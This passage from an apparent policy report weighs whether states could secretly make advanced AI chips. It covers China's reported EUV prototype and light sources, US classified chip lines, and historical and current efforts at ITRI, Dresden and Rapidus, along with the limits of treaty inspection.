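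People in the industry heard such stories but were unsure whether to believe them. In April, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. In May, Hutcheson (2025) wondered in *The Chip Insider®* whether talk of a Chinese EUV breakthrough was another case of the media going beyond the facts. Merien (2025), in *China's all-or-nothing race for chip independence*, writes that rumours had circulated for months before December. Newspaper readers could not check these rumours, but inspectors with a right of access could have asked to visit the institutes named in them.

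The project became public because people on or near it talked. No government appears to have published what it knew before then. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) quotes a China watcher calling the affair a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. However, an intelligence service that had learned of the prototype might have kept quiet to protect its source.

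Officials may have had some reason to be suspicious. On 3 February 2023 ASML told the Dutch foreign ministry in confidence that a former employee in China had taken company data, according to a written answer by the trade minister, Schreinemacher (2023). No public evidence connects that theft with the Shenzhen laboratory. In January 2025 the United States put a Changchun optics institute on its Entity List. It is presumably the institute that worked on the prototype, but the listing does not show that American officials knew about the machine.

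In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that American officials were worried about EUV technology in China, which again raised the question of what officials knew. In *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de minister van Buitenlandse Handel* (2026), the Dutch member of parliament Hoogeveen asked whether the cabinet had already known of the allegation and whether Washington had shared any evidence. The internal note *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026) describes the Bloomberg article as passing on rumours. It is unclear whether the American officials were worried about the Shenzhen prototype or something else.

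### How far the prototype is from making chips

Sceptics consider the prototype much less important than the December headlines suggested. Tom's Hardware's *China's reverse-engineered Frankenstein EUV chipmaking tool hasn't produced a single chip* describes a machine cobbled together from disparate parts and unfit for any manufacturing. Jacobs, in *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality*, summarises that assessment and calls the machine "nonfunctional". This contradicts the claim that it produces light, unless "nonfunctional" means only that it cannot make chips. The two sides otherwise agree on much, since Reuters' own sources called the prototype crude and said its optics needed much more work.

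The optics are probably the hardest part to replace. Only the German company Zeiss makes mirrors good enough for ASML's EUV machines, and even the best ones absorb about 30 per cent of the light at each reflection. After ten mirrors, about 2.8 per cent of the light is left. If each mirror reflected 60 per cent instead of 70, only 0.6 per cent would be left. The mirrors also have to be smooth and accurately shaped, or the pattern will blur. The Shenzhen team reportedly made its machine many times larger than ASML's to get more power, which might compensate for lost light but would not sharpen the image.

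Jacobs adds that ASML's machine depends on thousands of specialised subsystems, on proprietary software and on know-how spread across many companies. An engineer who spent ten years on the light source might know little about the mirrors.

By contrast, Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, had no doubt that China could build a working EUV machine and thought the only question was when, because commercial machines already exist. ASML spent years finding out whether the method could work at all. It built its first working prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with EUV appeared in 2019. A Chinese team can avoid many of the approaches that failed, especially if some of its members were at ASML when it tried them.

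Koch's argument is better evidence that the Shenzhen team will eventually succeed than that it will do so on schedule. The 2028 target would give the team three years to get from a working prototype to working chips, and 2030 would give it five. However, ASML's 18 years ended with a machine that customers could run profitably around the clock. A state that wanted a few thousand AI processors could make do with a much less reliable and economical machine.

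### Light sources shown in 2026

The work is now much less secret. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, told foreign journalists on 29 September 2026 that China was developing EUV equipment, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为余承东* (2026). He gave no timetable and said that China still relied on DUV for advanced chips.

Two weeks later, trade publications reported on a prototype EUV light source shown at an industrial fair in Shanghai. Its maker, Langdao Silex, was founded in 2024 and grew out of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University. Its investors include a fund linked to SMIC, according to HK01's *挑戰ASML壟斷？*. The company claims an output of more than 15 watts, over 100 hours of continuous operation, and 90 per cent domestic components. But it showed the source switched off, so nobody outside the company could check these figures, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype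 EUV light source*. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts mass production three to five years away.

ASML's commercial machines had sources of about 250 watts by 2018–2019. Engineers measure that power at the "intermediate focus", the point where the light enters the rest of the scanner. Tom's Hardware suspects that Langdao measured its 15 watts at the plasma, where there is considerably more light.

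A weak source makes a scanner slow, but a slow scanner might be good enough for a secret programme. Suppose a scanner with a 250 W source exposes 100 wafers an hour, the rate assumed for Albany, and that its speed falls in proportion to power. With 15 W at the intermediate focus, it would expose six wafers an hour. On the other Albany assumptions, 60 per cent uptime and 15 EUV layers, it could handle about 2,100 wafers a year, or about 700 if only a third of the 15 W reached the intermediate focus. Making 1,000 H100-sized processors with the poor process took 930 wafers. A source that no chipmaker would buy might therefore be almost strong enough for a violation of that size, provided somebody had the rest of the scanner, which Langdao doesn't claim to have.

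Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that South Korean specialists doubt China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV researcher at Hanyang University, suggests that the publicity may be meant to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. He recalls that a Chinese DUV machine caused similar excitement a few years ago, and says he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University says state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and attract money. These motives explain why a company would exhibit a prototype, but they fit the Shenzhen laboratory badly, because its managers went to great lengths to prevent publicity.

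In November another company, EUVIC Optics, announced that it had raised about 50 million yuan ($7 million), mainly from the Singapore investor Vertex Ventures. iXBT's *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026) reports EUVIC's claim to have built China's first engineering prototype of a laser-driven EUV source. The claim is hard to reconcile with Langdao's exhibit a month earlier, and even harder to reconcile with the Shenzhen laboratory, unless EUVIC means something narrower by "engineering prototype". EUVIC says its source can already help engineers inspect chips for defects and develop photoresists. A laboratory could own an EUV source for these ordinary uses, so an inspector who found one could not assume that it belonged to a scanner.

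### One machine compared with continuous production

The Shenzhen case shows that a state can hide one large research machine from the public for months, and perhaps the project behind it for several years. It cannot be used to estimate how likely such secrecy is to succeed. Outsiders know about this laboratory because somebody talked, and a similar project whose members all kept quiet would be missing from any list of known cases.

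China also had no duty to declare the machine, and nobody had a right to inspect it. An agreement could change both, and could give employees a protected way to report what they had seen. The engineers with false names would probably still have been afraid to report.

Making chips continuously would be harder to hide than testing a prototype. A prototype scanner can stand idle for weeks while someone repairs a mirror, and it needs few wafers. A production line needs constant deliveries and many more tools, and its finished chips have to leave the building, so inspectors would have more signs to look for.

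Even the production of chipmaking tools can attract attention quickly. In July 2026 journalists revealed that a state-owned Shanghai company called Aishengna had begun mass production of immersion DUV machines, with about five planned for that year and 20 for the next. It was founded in August 2023 and has no website. The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* identifies it through an unnamed source, and corporate and recruitment records show it shares an address with a lithography startup. Aishengna stayed obscure for almost three years, but the story came out before the company was due to finish its first year's deliveries.

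Analysts can also learn how a chip was made by examining the finished product. Six days before the Shenzhen story appeared, the research firm TechInsights reported that it had examined the processor in a new Huawei phone and found that SMIC had improved its manufacturing technology (Bloomberg Government, *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds*, 2025). TechInsights could examine the processor because anyone can buy the phone. A ministry could use secretly made AI processors in its own data centre without selling any, so analysts would have none to buy.

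## US government laboratories that make chips for secret uses

The US National Security Agency (NSA) has made chips for its own supercomputers. According to its museum's website, it opened a chip plant in 1991 because it could not easily buy the chips it needed and some of them were highly classified. Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico and MIT Lincoln Laboratory in Massachusetts also run chip lines that the Defense Department has accredited as trusted suppliers. A state laboratory can evidently make chips for years without revealing what they do. It is much less clear that a state could hide the laboratory itself, or make AI chips there in useful numbers.

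### The NSA's line at Fort Meade

The NSA's chip plant, the Special Processing Laboratory, is at the agency's headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland. The fullest account of it is the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Microelectronics Chip Manufacturing* (1995), an audit that became available in censored form in 2024. In fiscal year 1983, the NSA decided to make its own application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are chips designed for one job, because companies with the necessary skills did not want to meet its security requirements and delivery schedules. Construction lasted from 1986 to 1990, and the line became fully operational in January 1991. The building and equipment cost about $125 million and included a cleanroom of 20,000 square feet (about 1,900 m²) for 150 mm wafers.

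National Semiconductor, a Californian chipmaker, supplied the manufacturing process. According to the auditors, it also operated the line until January 1991, when the NSA took control. However, *National Security Agency markets commercial ASICs* (Wirbel, 1997) and *NSA seeking new business for in-house CMOS wafer fab* (Rhea) describe the company as still running the line later in the decade. The auditors mention a support contract, so company staff may have kept operating the tools under NSA management.

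Rhea's figures come from Leland Miller, the NSA's marketing director for microelectronics, who was looking for customers at a conference in the late 1990s. Miller said the line typically started 1,000 wafers a month, with features of 1,000, 800 and 500 nm. Yearly output had just risen from 350,000 to 450,000 dies, and the line was processing about 150 designs at once. Customers included NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Sandia, a naval research centre in San Diego, and others Miller would identify only as "the intelligence community". Wirbel also names Mykotronx, a company that worked with the NSA on encryption chips, as a customer.

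On these figures, Fort Meade started 12,000 wafers a year, more than the 10,000 full-flow wafers that Albany gives as its minimum capacity. But Fort Meade's 150 mm wafers had only a quarter of the area of Albany's 300 mm wafers, and their features were about a hundred times larger than the sizes in Albany's current node names. A treaty that counted wafer starts without recording wafer size and node would wrongly rank Fort Meade's line above Albany's.

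It is unclear how long the Fort Meade line kept making chips. The Department of Defense's *OSD RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2006) mentions a mandate from the NSA's director to continue wafer operations.

### Sandia and Lincoln

Sandia develops the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. In 2016, a Lockheed Martin subsidiary ran it for the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency. Sandia's MESA complex in Albuquerque has a silicon fab from 1988 and one from 2006 for compound semiconductors such as gallium arsenide. According to *Microelectronics Overview* (Sanchez and Molley, 2016), a set of slides for possible partners, the silicon fab processed 150 mm wafers at 350 nm, could start 1,000 a year, and had delivered more than 30,000 radiation-hardened ASICs. The slides list the B61 bomb and the W87 and W88 warheads as the weapons MESA supplies. The silicon fab now uses 200 mm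 wafers, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's Microelectronics Commons Partnerships and Capabilities*.

MIT operates Lincoln Laboratory at Hanscom Air Force Base, mostly under an Air Force contract. The laboratory's customer brochure, *Microsystems Prototyping Foundry* (2023), advertises a 90 nm line for 200 mm wafers with more than 100 tools, including 193 nm lithography. According to the laboratory's *Microelectronics Laboratory*, about 60 people run the line in three shifts, five days a week, and it supports more than 40 programmes. The only output figure dates from 1995, when the Inspector General's auditors put it at 1,000 chips a year.

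Lincoln is the least certain of the three examples of secret production. It holds the same category of Defense Department accreditation as Sandia, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Rad-Hard Electronics and Trusted Services* says Sandia's covers both classified and unclassified chips. Lincoln can therefore presumably make classified chips, but its brochure does not name any.

### Why the government wanted its own lines

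A company that makes a chip sees the design and could copy it, or make a change that the customer might never find among millions of transistors. With an encryption chip, either could let an adversary read the messages it protects. The NSA therefore needed a manufacturer it could trust.

Sandia and Lincoln also make chips that survive radiation. An energetic particle leaves a trail of electric charge through a chip, and this charge can flip a stored bit. Over time, radiation also traps charge in the insulating layers, which changes the voltage at which transistors switch. Lincoln's process reduces bit flips by building each transistor in a very thin film of silicon on an insulator. With less silicon under it, the transistor collects less stray charge. Few commercial customers need this protection, and providing it does not require the latest node.

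The orders are also tiny. The Inspector General's auditors estimated that Defense Department organisations bought fewer than 8,000 ASICs in fiscal year 1993, not counting those already mounted on circuit boards. One Air Force depot paid $250,000 for about 200 ASICs. The Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency had paid Texas Instruments to develop methods for a small, flexible fab that might cost $30 million instead of $175 million and make 50,000 chips a year. None of the military organisations that had considered buying one planned to do so.

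Cost eventually pushed the government back towards commercial plants. Circuits Assembly's *DoD Task Force Says No to Trusted Foundry* reports that a Defense Science Board task force concluded the Defense Department could not afford to maintain its own trusted foundry. None of these production lines is an example of a government keeping its own fab at the leading edge.

### Secret products and secret factories

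The three laboratories kept different things from the public.

| | Building | Existence of the line | Designs | Quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Meade | On a well-known site | Public by about 1990 | Many classified | Some totals given in the late 1990s; the audit's capacity figures still censored in 2024 |
| Sandia | Public | Public | Some classified | Totals published |
| Lincoln | Public | Public and advertised | Accredited as a trusted supplier; no classified product named | 1,000 chips a year in 1995; no current figure |

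The NSA complex at Fort Meade comes closest to a secret factory. About 20,000 people worked there, and it had no sign in front until 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shhhh! It's an NSA Museum, but Spy Agency Is Unclear on Concept* (1994). A chip line could receive deliveries there without attracting much attention. But the NSA had sent Congress a justification for the building in January 1983. *NSA Wafer Fab* (1994), a post to a cryptography mailing list, says the plant had been common knowledge since 1989–90. The post alone is weak evidence, but Miller told Rhea that the NSA had exhibited at technical conferences since 1993. If the post is right, outsiders knew about the line before it was fully operational, so it may never have produced chips in secret.

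The NSA also had a Microelectronics Research Laboratory, which Wirbel places at an undisclosed location in Maryland, but Rhea describes a research laboratory at the Fort Meade facility. If Wirbel is right, the NSA kept the laboratory's location secret, but not its existence. None of these sources can rule out a completely secret factory elsewhere.

A government can keep a chip secret without making it in its own laboratory. *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) reports that the Defense Department and the NSA started a programme in 2004 to buy chips from trusted commercial plants, and that IBM received a ten-year contract. The Trusted Access Program Office, which the NSA created to manage access to these plants, advertised the ability to make designs classified up to the "secret" level. IBM's plants were publicly known and also served ordinary customers.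 When IBM sold them in 2015, the contract passed to the American arm of GlobalFoundries, whose main investor belonged to the government of the United Arab Emirates. The United States was apparently confident that it could protect its designs even when the plants had a foreign owner.

Sometimes the process isn't secret either. In an ordinary, open example of the development route, Lincoln announced in June 2020 that it had transferred its radiation-hardened 90 nm process to SkyWater, a commercial foundry (MIT News, *Lincoln Laboratory transfers integrated circuit process to industry*).

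### How far these lines are from AI chips

Judging by transistor counts, these lines could contribute little to AI computing. Fort Meade made 450,000 dies in its best reported year. If each had about 3.2 million transistors, like a mid-1990s Pentium, together they would have about as many transistors as 18 H100s. That is just above the 16-chip cluster limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

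Sandia's silicon fab could do even less. Intel's first Pentium II, a 350 nm processor, had 7.5 million transistors on about 200 mm². A 150 mm wafer holds about 64 dies of that size, so 1,000 wafers would hold about 64,000. Even if every die worked, together they would have only as many transistors as six H100s.

Lincoln's 90 nm process is much denser. In 2006 Nvidia sold a 90 nm graphics processor with 681 million transistors on about 480 mm², so about 117 of these processors would have as many transistors as one H100. Matching 1,000 H100s would take nearly 2,700 of Lincoln's wafers if every chip worked. That would be an unusual workload for 60 people who normally make prototypes for dozens of programmes. As with Zhejiang's 55 nm line, counting transistors makes the older processes look more capable than they are, and all three estimates leave out the memory and packaging.

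These laboratories made chips in small quantities, which were enough for their purposes. A few thousand encryption chips or a few hundred warhead parts can meet a government's whole requirement, while 10,000 AI processors might be only the lower end of a serious violation. The American lines are therefore evidence that a government can make chips for secret products, but they cannot show that a state could mass-produce advanced processors in secret.

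### Classified work as a reason to refuse inspection

A state would probably refuse to let foreign inspectors into lines like these, even if the lines could not make AI chips. The redactions in the Fort Meade audit, released in 2024, suggest how protective the US government is. Censors removed the discussion of the line's capacity and workload, and details of an equipment purchase that a member of Congress had asked about. They cited laws that protect the NSA's activities and intelligence methods. By then the figures were about 30 years old, and Miller had given a journalist the rate of wafer starts in the 1990s.

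The United States has secrets to protect in these laboratories. An inspector who saw the photomasks for an encryption chip might learn how it works. Test records from Sandia could show how much radiation a warhead's electronics can survive, and the number of chips made for one type of warhead could hint at how many the government was refurbishing. Wafer accounts could therefore be sensitive at a weapons laboratory, even though they would reveal little at an ordinary fab.

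The people who work there are also less useful as witnesses than imec's partners. MESA has more than 650 employees in a secure complex, but unlike imec, it has no rival companies waiting for wafers. Staff are used to making parts whose purpose they don't know, and could face prosecution for describing them to outsiders. A treaty's whistleblower protections would help only if they overrode secrecy laws.

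A government's own auditors can get into its secret chip laboratories. The Inspector General's auditors reviewed Fort Meade's production and delivery reports, and found that the NSA was not fully using the line because it had not considered making unclassified chips there. With those reports, they could have noticed a large, unexplained production run. But China and the United States would each be unlikely to accept the other's audit of its own laboratory as proof of compliance.

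A verifier would learn very little from being refused entry to a classified line. Suppose an honest state would refuse nine times out of ten, and a state secretly making AI chips there would always refuse. A refusal would then raise the odds of a violation by only about 11 per cent. Treating every refusal as a breach would mostly punish honest states, and some would not sign a treaty with that rule. Exempting classified lines would give a cheating state an obvious place to put its production.

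Old equipment makes a compromise possible. A state could declare the wafer size and finest lithography of each classified line, and inspectors could confirm only those facts, using methods that protect other secrets. A 350 nm line would need little further attention as long as it stayed at 350 nm. Sanchez and Molley reported in 2016 that Sandia was considering 90 nm technology and 300 mm tools for the period after 2025, so any exemption should end when a laboratory upgrades its equipment.

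Classified work at commercial fabs will be harder to deal with. GlobalFoundries stopped pursuing nodes below 12 nm in 2018, which left the Defense Department without a trusted source of the most advanced chips. Blessing reports that in 2024 the department awarded Intel $3 billion to provide them under a programme called Secure Enclave. Secret military chips may share a site with the tools that inspectors would most want to see, and the government could declare part of a leading-edge fab off limits for reasons unrelated to AI.

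China could use the same argument at its research institutes. The United States alleges that the Institute of Microelectronics develops or produces advanced chips for military use. If inspectors asked to visit, China could reply that the United States itself had called the work there military and would not admit foreigners to Sandia either.

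## Research lines that tried to become factories: ITRI, Dresden and Rapidus

The American laboratories never had to grow, because a few thousand chips a year met their customers' needs. Governments backed three other research lines and wanted them to become factories. Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) produced two successful chipmakers in the 1980s. East Germany's microelectronics centre in Dresden, which obtained some of its tools secretly, developed a celebrated memory chip but never made it in volume. Rapidus, a Japanese company, is still trying to turn its 2 nm pilot line into a fab.

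### ITRI's demonstration plant

When Taiwan's government founded ITRI in 1973, the island assembled electronics for foreign companies but made almost no chips. According to Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance*, a former laboratory director at the American electronics company RCA proposed licensing RCA's technology instead of inventing a process, and the economy minister agreed to spend $10 million on the plan.

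ITRI signed its contract with RCA in March 1976. Chintay Shih, who led the engineers learning manufacturing, described the project in an interview for the Computer History Museum's *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2012). Many of the companies ITRI approached wanted to sell their technology without training anyone, but RCA took in nearly 40 engineers for a few months to a year. They studied design, manufacturing and testing, and worked with RCA's staff to find out why dies failed. ITRI bought the equipment and materials itself, to RCA's specifications, while the engineers' colleagues in Taiwan built the plant.

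According to Taipei Times (2025), the plant opened on 29 October 1977, only 19 months after the contract. It processed three-inch wafers, about 76 mm across. Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024) lists the plant's first products as chips for electronic watches and melody cards. Their features measured about 7 micrometres (7,000 nm), when the most advanced chips had features of about 3 micrometres. ITRI had chosen an old process that already worked.

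Robert Tsao, who worked on the project, told the Computer History Museum that RCA would guarantee the yield only if ITRI used the same equipment as RCA's own factory. This condition nearly stopped the project, because Taiwanese law required public bidding for large purchases and the lowest bidder might have offered different machines. Tsao got round the law by ordering through a government trading office in New York, then spent almost a year under investigation.

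ITRI also had to send its photomask designs abroad on magnetic tape because Taiwan had no machine to make the masks. The military blocked the tape because the contents looked like gibberish. It eventually assigned an inspector to watch the engineers, but by Tsao's account the inspector had no idea what he was looking at. A treaty inspector who had never worked in a fab might have the same difficulty.

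RCA had guaranteed a yield of 17 per cent, according to Tsao's interviewer, and the plant reached 70 to 80 per cent. Asterisk reports that it reached 70 per cent within six months, compared with 50 per cent at RCA's own factories. Shih, however, told Taiwan Today that mass production came quickly but the plant took a few years to overtake RCA. Tsao attributes the result to new equipment, a low target and overqualified engineers, several with doctorates from Princeton. Shih also credits the operators, who were unusually careful with numbers.

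By 1978 Taiwan was making more than a million chips a year with RCA's technology, according to Asterisk. The chips were small, so even a small line could have made that many. If each measured 10 mm², which is a guess, a three-inch wafer would hold about 400 chips, of which about 280 would work. The plant could then have made a million chips a year from some 3,600 wafers, or about ten a day. Those wafers would have had about the same total area as 230 modern 300 mm wafers.

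### How ITRI's plants became UMC and TSMC

The government launched United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) in 1980 to make chips commercially. According to Asterisk, ITRI gave the demonstration plant to UMC, but Shih and Tsao, who were both there, say ITRI kept it. Shih explains that the plant was built for experiments and that its three-inch wafers were going out of date. ITRI also needed a research line, and enough people to run it, for the next generation of technology.

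ITRI helped UMC build a new factory for four-inch wafers in Hsinchu's new science park. UMC gave the government 15 per cent of its stock in return for the technology and started production in April 1982, six years after the RCA contract. Shih says that lessons from the first plant let UMC catch up with the rest of the world within a year. But Tsao, who ran UMC, recalls that the company was working at 5 micrometres when the industry had reached 2.5.

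UMC's hardest problem was finding enough orders. In 1983 it did well selling dialling chips during a boom in telephone exports, but when the boom ended, its lines had almost nothing to make for about half a year. Tsao estimates that a chip factory had to run at about 60 per cent of capacity to break even. A ministry that wanted AI chips for itself would not have this problem, because it could fill the line with its own orders from the first day.

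ITRI's research plant became TSMC's factory. It was the second plant ITRI had built, designed for six-inch wafers, and by Tsao's account it took five years and $100 million. TSMC rented it when the company started in 1987, and took on 500 to 600 trained people along with it. Tsao complains that TSMC paid only $2 million in rent, while ITRI gave it $7 million to subsidise the cost. He was running TSMC's main competitor, so his account of the terms may not be neutral. But Shih, who had no such quarrel, also describes the six-inch laboratory as the place where TSMC began.

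The plant's capacity is uncertain. When asked about ITRI's capacity, Tsao said "about 20,000 pieces", presumably wafers, but didn't make clear which plant he meant or whether the figure was monthly or annual. If he meant three-inch wafers a year, their total area would equal that of about 1,300 modern wafers a year. If he meant six-inch wafers a month, it would equal that of about 62,000 modern wafers a year.

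UMC needed a new building on empty land, and anyone comparing aerial photographs would have seen it. TSMC's first building was already standing, with its tools and staff inside. The main change in 1987 was who controlled it, and an inspector would have learned more about that from the lease than from photographs.

### Dresden's one-megabit chip

East Germany had no Western partner to supply chipmaking technology, as RCA had done for ITRI. Western governments restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to the Soviet bloc, so East Germany combined tools from its own manufacturer, Carl Zeiss Jena, with machines and documents obtained illegally in the West. The Stasi, its security service, helped find and smuggle them.

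Much of East Germany's most advanced chip work took place in Dresden, at a research institute founded by the physicist Werner Hartmann in 1961. In September 1988 the institute, by then called the Centre for Microelectronics Dresden, presented the country's leader, Erich Honecker, with its first one-megabit memory chip, the U61000. Japanese companies had begun mass-producing such chips about two years earlier.

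A sample shows that a design can work, but it is poor evidence that the chip can be produced in quantity. The U61000 measured 12.60 by 4.53 mm, or about 57 mm². Even a 100 mm wafer would hold about 108 dies of that size, so a line with a yield of 1 per cent would get roughly one good chip from every wafer. That would be enough to provide a sample for a ceremony, but far too few to supply a computer industry. The engineers later revised the design at least twice, and only the last version was meant for production.

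It is unclear how many U61000s Dresden eventually made, or at what yield, but East Germany never had the reliable mass supply it wanted. Even the previous generation was expensive to make. In November 1989 a senior official told the ruling party's Central Committee that one 256-kilobit chip cost 534 East German marks to make, when the world price was 4 or 5 West German marks. At the rate the state used for its own trade accounts, roughly four and a half East German marks to one West German mark, making the chip cost about 25 times as much as buying it.

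East Germany could make simpler chips in large numbers. In 1989 a factory in Frankfurt an der Oder with 8,200 employees produced 110 million integrated circuits, about 70 per cent of the national total. So the country had experienced operators and knew how to run a large plant. Advanced memory required much cleaner rooms, purer materials and more precise machines, all of which the embargo made hard to get.

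Smuggling probably made the yield problem worse. A factory that buys a tool openly also gets installation engineers, spare parts, software updates and help when results drift. Dresden could expect little of this for a machine bought through a front company. It also could not easily buy several identical machines, and every mismatched tool needs its own adjustments. ITRI had almost the opposite experience, because RCA chose the machines and helped the engineers use them.

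The comparison is imperfect, though, because a one-megabit memory was far harder to make than a watch chip and Dresden had very little time. The Berlin Wall opened 14 months after the presentation to Honecker. In July 1990 East Germany adopted the West German mark, and its customers could buy much cheaper chips from abroad. Nobody can know what yield the engineers would have reached by 1993. The people and their skills outlasted East Germany, and Dresden later attracted large fabs from Siemens and the American company AMD.

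Dresden is the closest historical case to a research institute supplied in secret, but it does not prove that such projects fail. East Germany wanted millions of memory chips to modernise its economy, whereas a state that planned to violate an AI agreement might want only a few thousand processors and could tolerate a cost 25 times the market price. Dresden's finances would not have stopped such a state, but its yield would have been an obstacle, because an AI processor is many times larger than a one-megabit memory chip.

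### Rapidus and its 2 nm pilot line

Rapidus is more ambitious than either of the older projects. Founded in 2022, it aims to go directly to 2 nm in a country that had fallen many generations behind in processor manufacturing. *Japan's Rapidus ramps up 2nm chip plans* (Jacobs, 2026) describes a process that originated at IBM, whose researchers have passed on key parts of it and are helping to adapt it for mass production. Rapidus sent more than 100 engineers to work with IBM at Albany, and it has been a partner of imec since December 2022. Both research centres have therefore openly given a future fab the kind of help a secret programme might want.

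The first EUV scanner reached Rapidus's plant at Chitose, in Hokkaido, Japan, in December 2024. The pilot line started in April 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). On 10 July 2025, engineers measured a working 2 nm transistor.

More than a year later, the line had reportedly not produced working static random-access memory (SRAM), which processors use for the data they need most quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the company had missed a target to demonstrate SRAM by the summer of 2026. A standard SRAM cell has six transistors, which must all work together and connect to the wiring above. The report doesn't make clear whether single cells were failing or only large groups of them. Hardwareluxx's *Probleme bei der SRAM-Fertigung*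 adds that Rapidus was still struggling to control dust and other particles in its cleanrooms. Rapidus would not discuss the details.

Rapidus changed its schedule on 3 December 2026. It now expects to produce some chips in the year ending March 2028 and others in the following year or later, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*. A spokesperson blamed the rising demands of potential customers. UDN's *追趕台積電遇瓶頸 Rapidus高效能AI晶片量產傳延至2028年*, which draws on the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, also attributes the change to technical bottlenecks. Both explanations could be true, since a barely stable process will have the most trouble with the most demanding designs.

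The delay affects the chips that would matter to an AI agreement. UDN reports that the standard version of the process is for cars and robots, and that customers could get its design kit early in 2027. The kit for high-performance AI chips should follow around 2028. Rapidus therefore expects to need at least three years to get from starting its pilot line to starting AI chip production, even with public support, legal access to every supplier and IBM's help.

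Rapidus's funding is far larger than ITRI's $10 million. Hardwareluxx puts the state support already planned at more than 2 trillion yen, and CNA puts it at $15 billion. UDN's *Rapidus出師不利？* reports that support could reach 3.2 trillion yen by 2029. In February 2026 Rapidus also raised 267.6 billion yen (about $1.7 billion) from the government and more than 30 private partners. Customers have been slower to commit. James (2026), in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, counted 60 potential customers in July but found none that had promised to buy in volume.

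DonanımHaber's *Japon Rapidus, 2nm atılımında gaza basıyor* gives a Rapidus plan for 6,000 wafers a month in 2027, 25,000 in 2028 and eventually 60,000. The plan appears to predate the December delay, so the dates have probably slipped. At the rate assumed for a commercial fab in the Albany calculation, 250 to 300 wafers a month per lithography scanner, the plant would need 20 to 24 scanners for 6,000 wafers a month, 83 to 100 for 25,000 and at least 200 for 60,000. These totals include DUV machines, and a 2 nm process may need more scanners.

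A line would threaten an agreement long before it reached such numbers. DonanımHaber gives the density of Rapidus's process as 237 million transistors per square millimetre, against about 98 million on the H100. Real chips fall well short of the advertised maximum, so suppose that a processor with as many transistors as an H100 would measure 500 mm². A wafer would hold 111 of them. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, nine would be flawless, compared with one for a die of the H100's size. About 110 wafers could then yield 1,000 processors, while dies of the H100's size would require 930 wafers. A fab that starts 6,000 wafers a month starts 110 in little more than half a day.

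Rapidus may still be far from 0.5 defects per square centimetre. But if a more advanced research line reached that defect density, a verifier who kept using the H100's die size would underestimate the number of processors by a factor of eight.

### Why yield takes so long

Yield rises through learning cycles like those that companies pay for at imec. In each cycle, engineers trace failed dies to a step in the process and change that step. More money can buy better measuring tools and hire more engineers, but the engineers still have to wait for results before they can respond to them.

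A simple model shows how much the length of a cycle matters. Suppose a new process starts with 5 fatal defects per square centimetre and each cycle removes 30 per cent of those that remain. After n cycles the defect density is:

D = 5 × 0.7^n

If engineers wait for finished chips before making each change, a cycle takes about three months, the time a leading-edge wafer spends in a fab.

| Defects per cm² to reach | Cycles needed | Time at three months a cycle | Time at one month a cycle |
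|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 21 months | 7 months |
| 0.1 | 11 | 33 months | 11 months |

The starting point and the 30 per cent are invented, and real progress is much less even. A team may learn nothing for months and then discover that one leaking valve caused half its defects. Batches can also overlap, and engineers can use short-loop wafers to test individual steps sooner. But the table helps to explain why Rapidus plans to process wafers singly instead of in large batches. The company markets this as a faster service for customers, and it should also shorten the wait between learning cycles.

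ITRI avoided most of this work by copying RCA, which had already found the main causes of failure. Because ITRI had the same machines, it could reuse RCA's solutions. ITRI reached a 70 per cent yield in six months, which is a poor guide to how fast a laboratory could develop a new process, but may be a much better guide to how fast a state could move a mature process from one of its own fabs to an institute with matching tools. Such a move would probably take longer today, because modern processes have far more steps than RCA's.

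An institute could truthfully report excellent yields on small test chips and still be far from able to make a large AI processor, because yield falls steeply as chip area grows. If defects land at random and a chip has a yield of Y, a chip with k times the area has a yield of Y^k. An H100-sized die has about 14 times the area of Dresden's memory chip. Had Dresden reached a yield of 50 per cent, about one in 20,000 H100-sized dies made with the same process would have been flawless. ITRI's 70 per cent yield on 10 mm² watch chips would correspond to less than one in a trillion.

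Engineers also learn slowly from making large processors, for the same reason. Cutting defects from 0.5 to 0.4 per square centimetre would raise the number of flawless H100-sized dies on a wafer from about one to between two and three. An engineer comparing two wafers could easily mistake chance variation for an improvement, and would want ten or more of each before trusting the difference.

Engineers therefore usually begin with arrays of memory. A tester writes a value into every cell and reads it back, and the address of each faulty cell shows where to look on the die. A dust particle might cause a single bad cell, while a whole row of bad cells probably has a broken wire. Testing a large array can reveal hundreds of defects, whereas a dead processor shows only that something is wrong. This is one reason that Rapidus's missing SRAM is such a bad sign, and that chipmakers in the 1980s used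 memory chips to develop new processes.

An inspector could watch a line for most of its learning period and never see an AI processor. She would see memory test chips, short-loop wafers and engineers changing recipes, just as she would on a genuine research line. A state could therefore bring a process to a good yield without breaking an agreement that covers only AI chips, then load the masks for an AI processor.

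### What had to grow, and who could have seen it

| | Research line | Volume production | Years between | Most visible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
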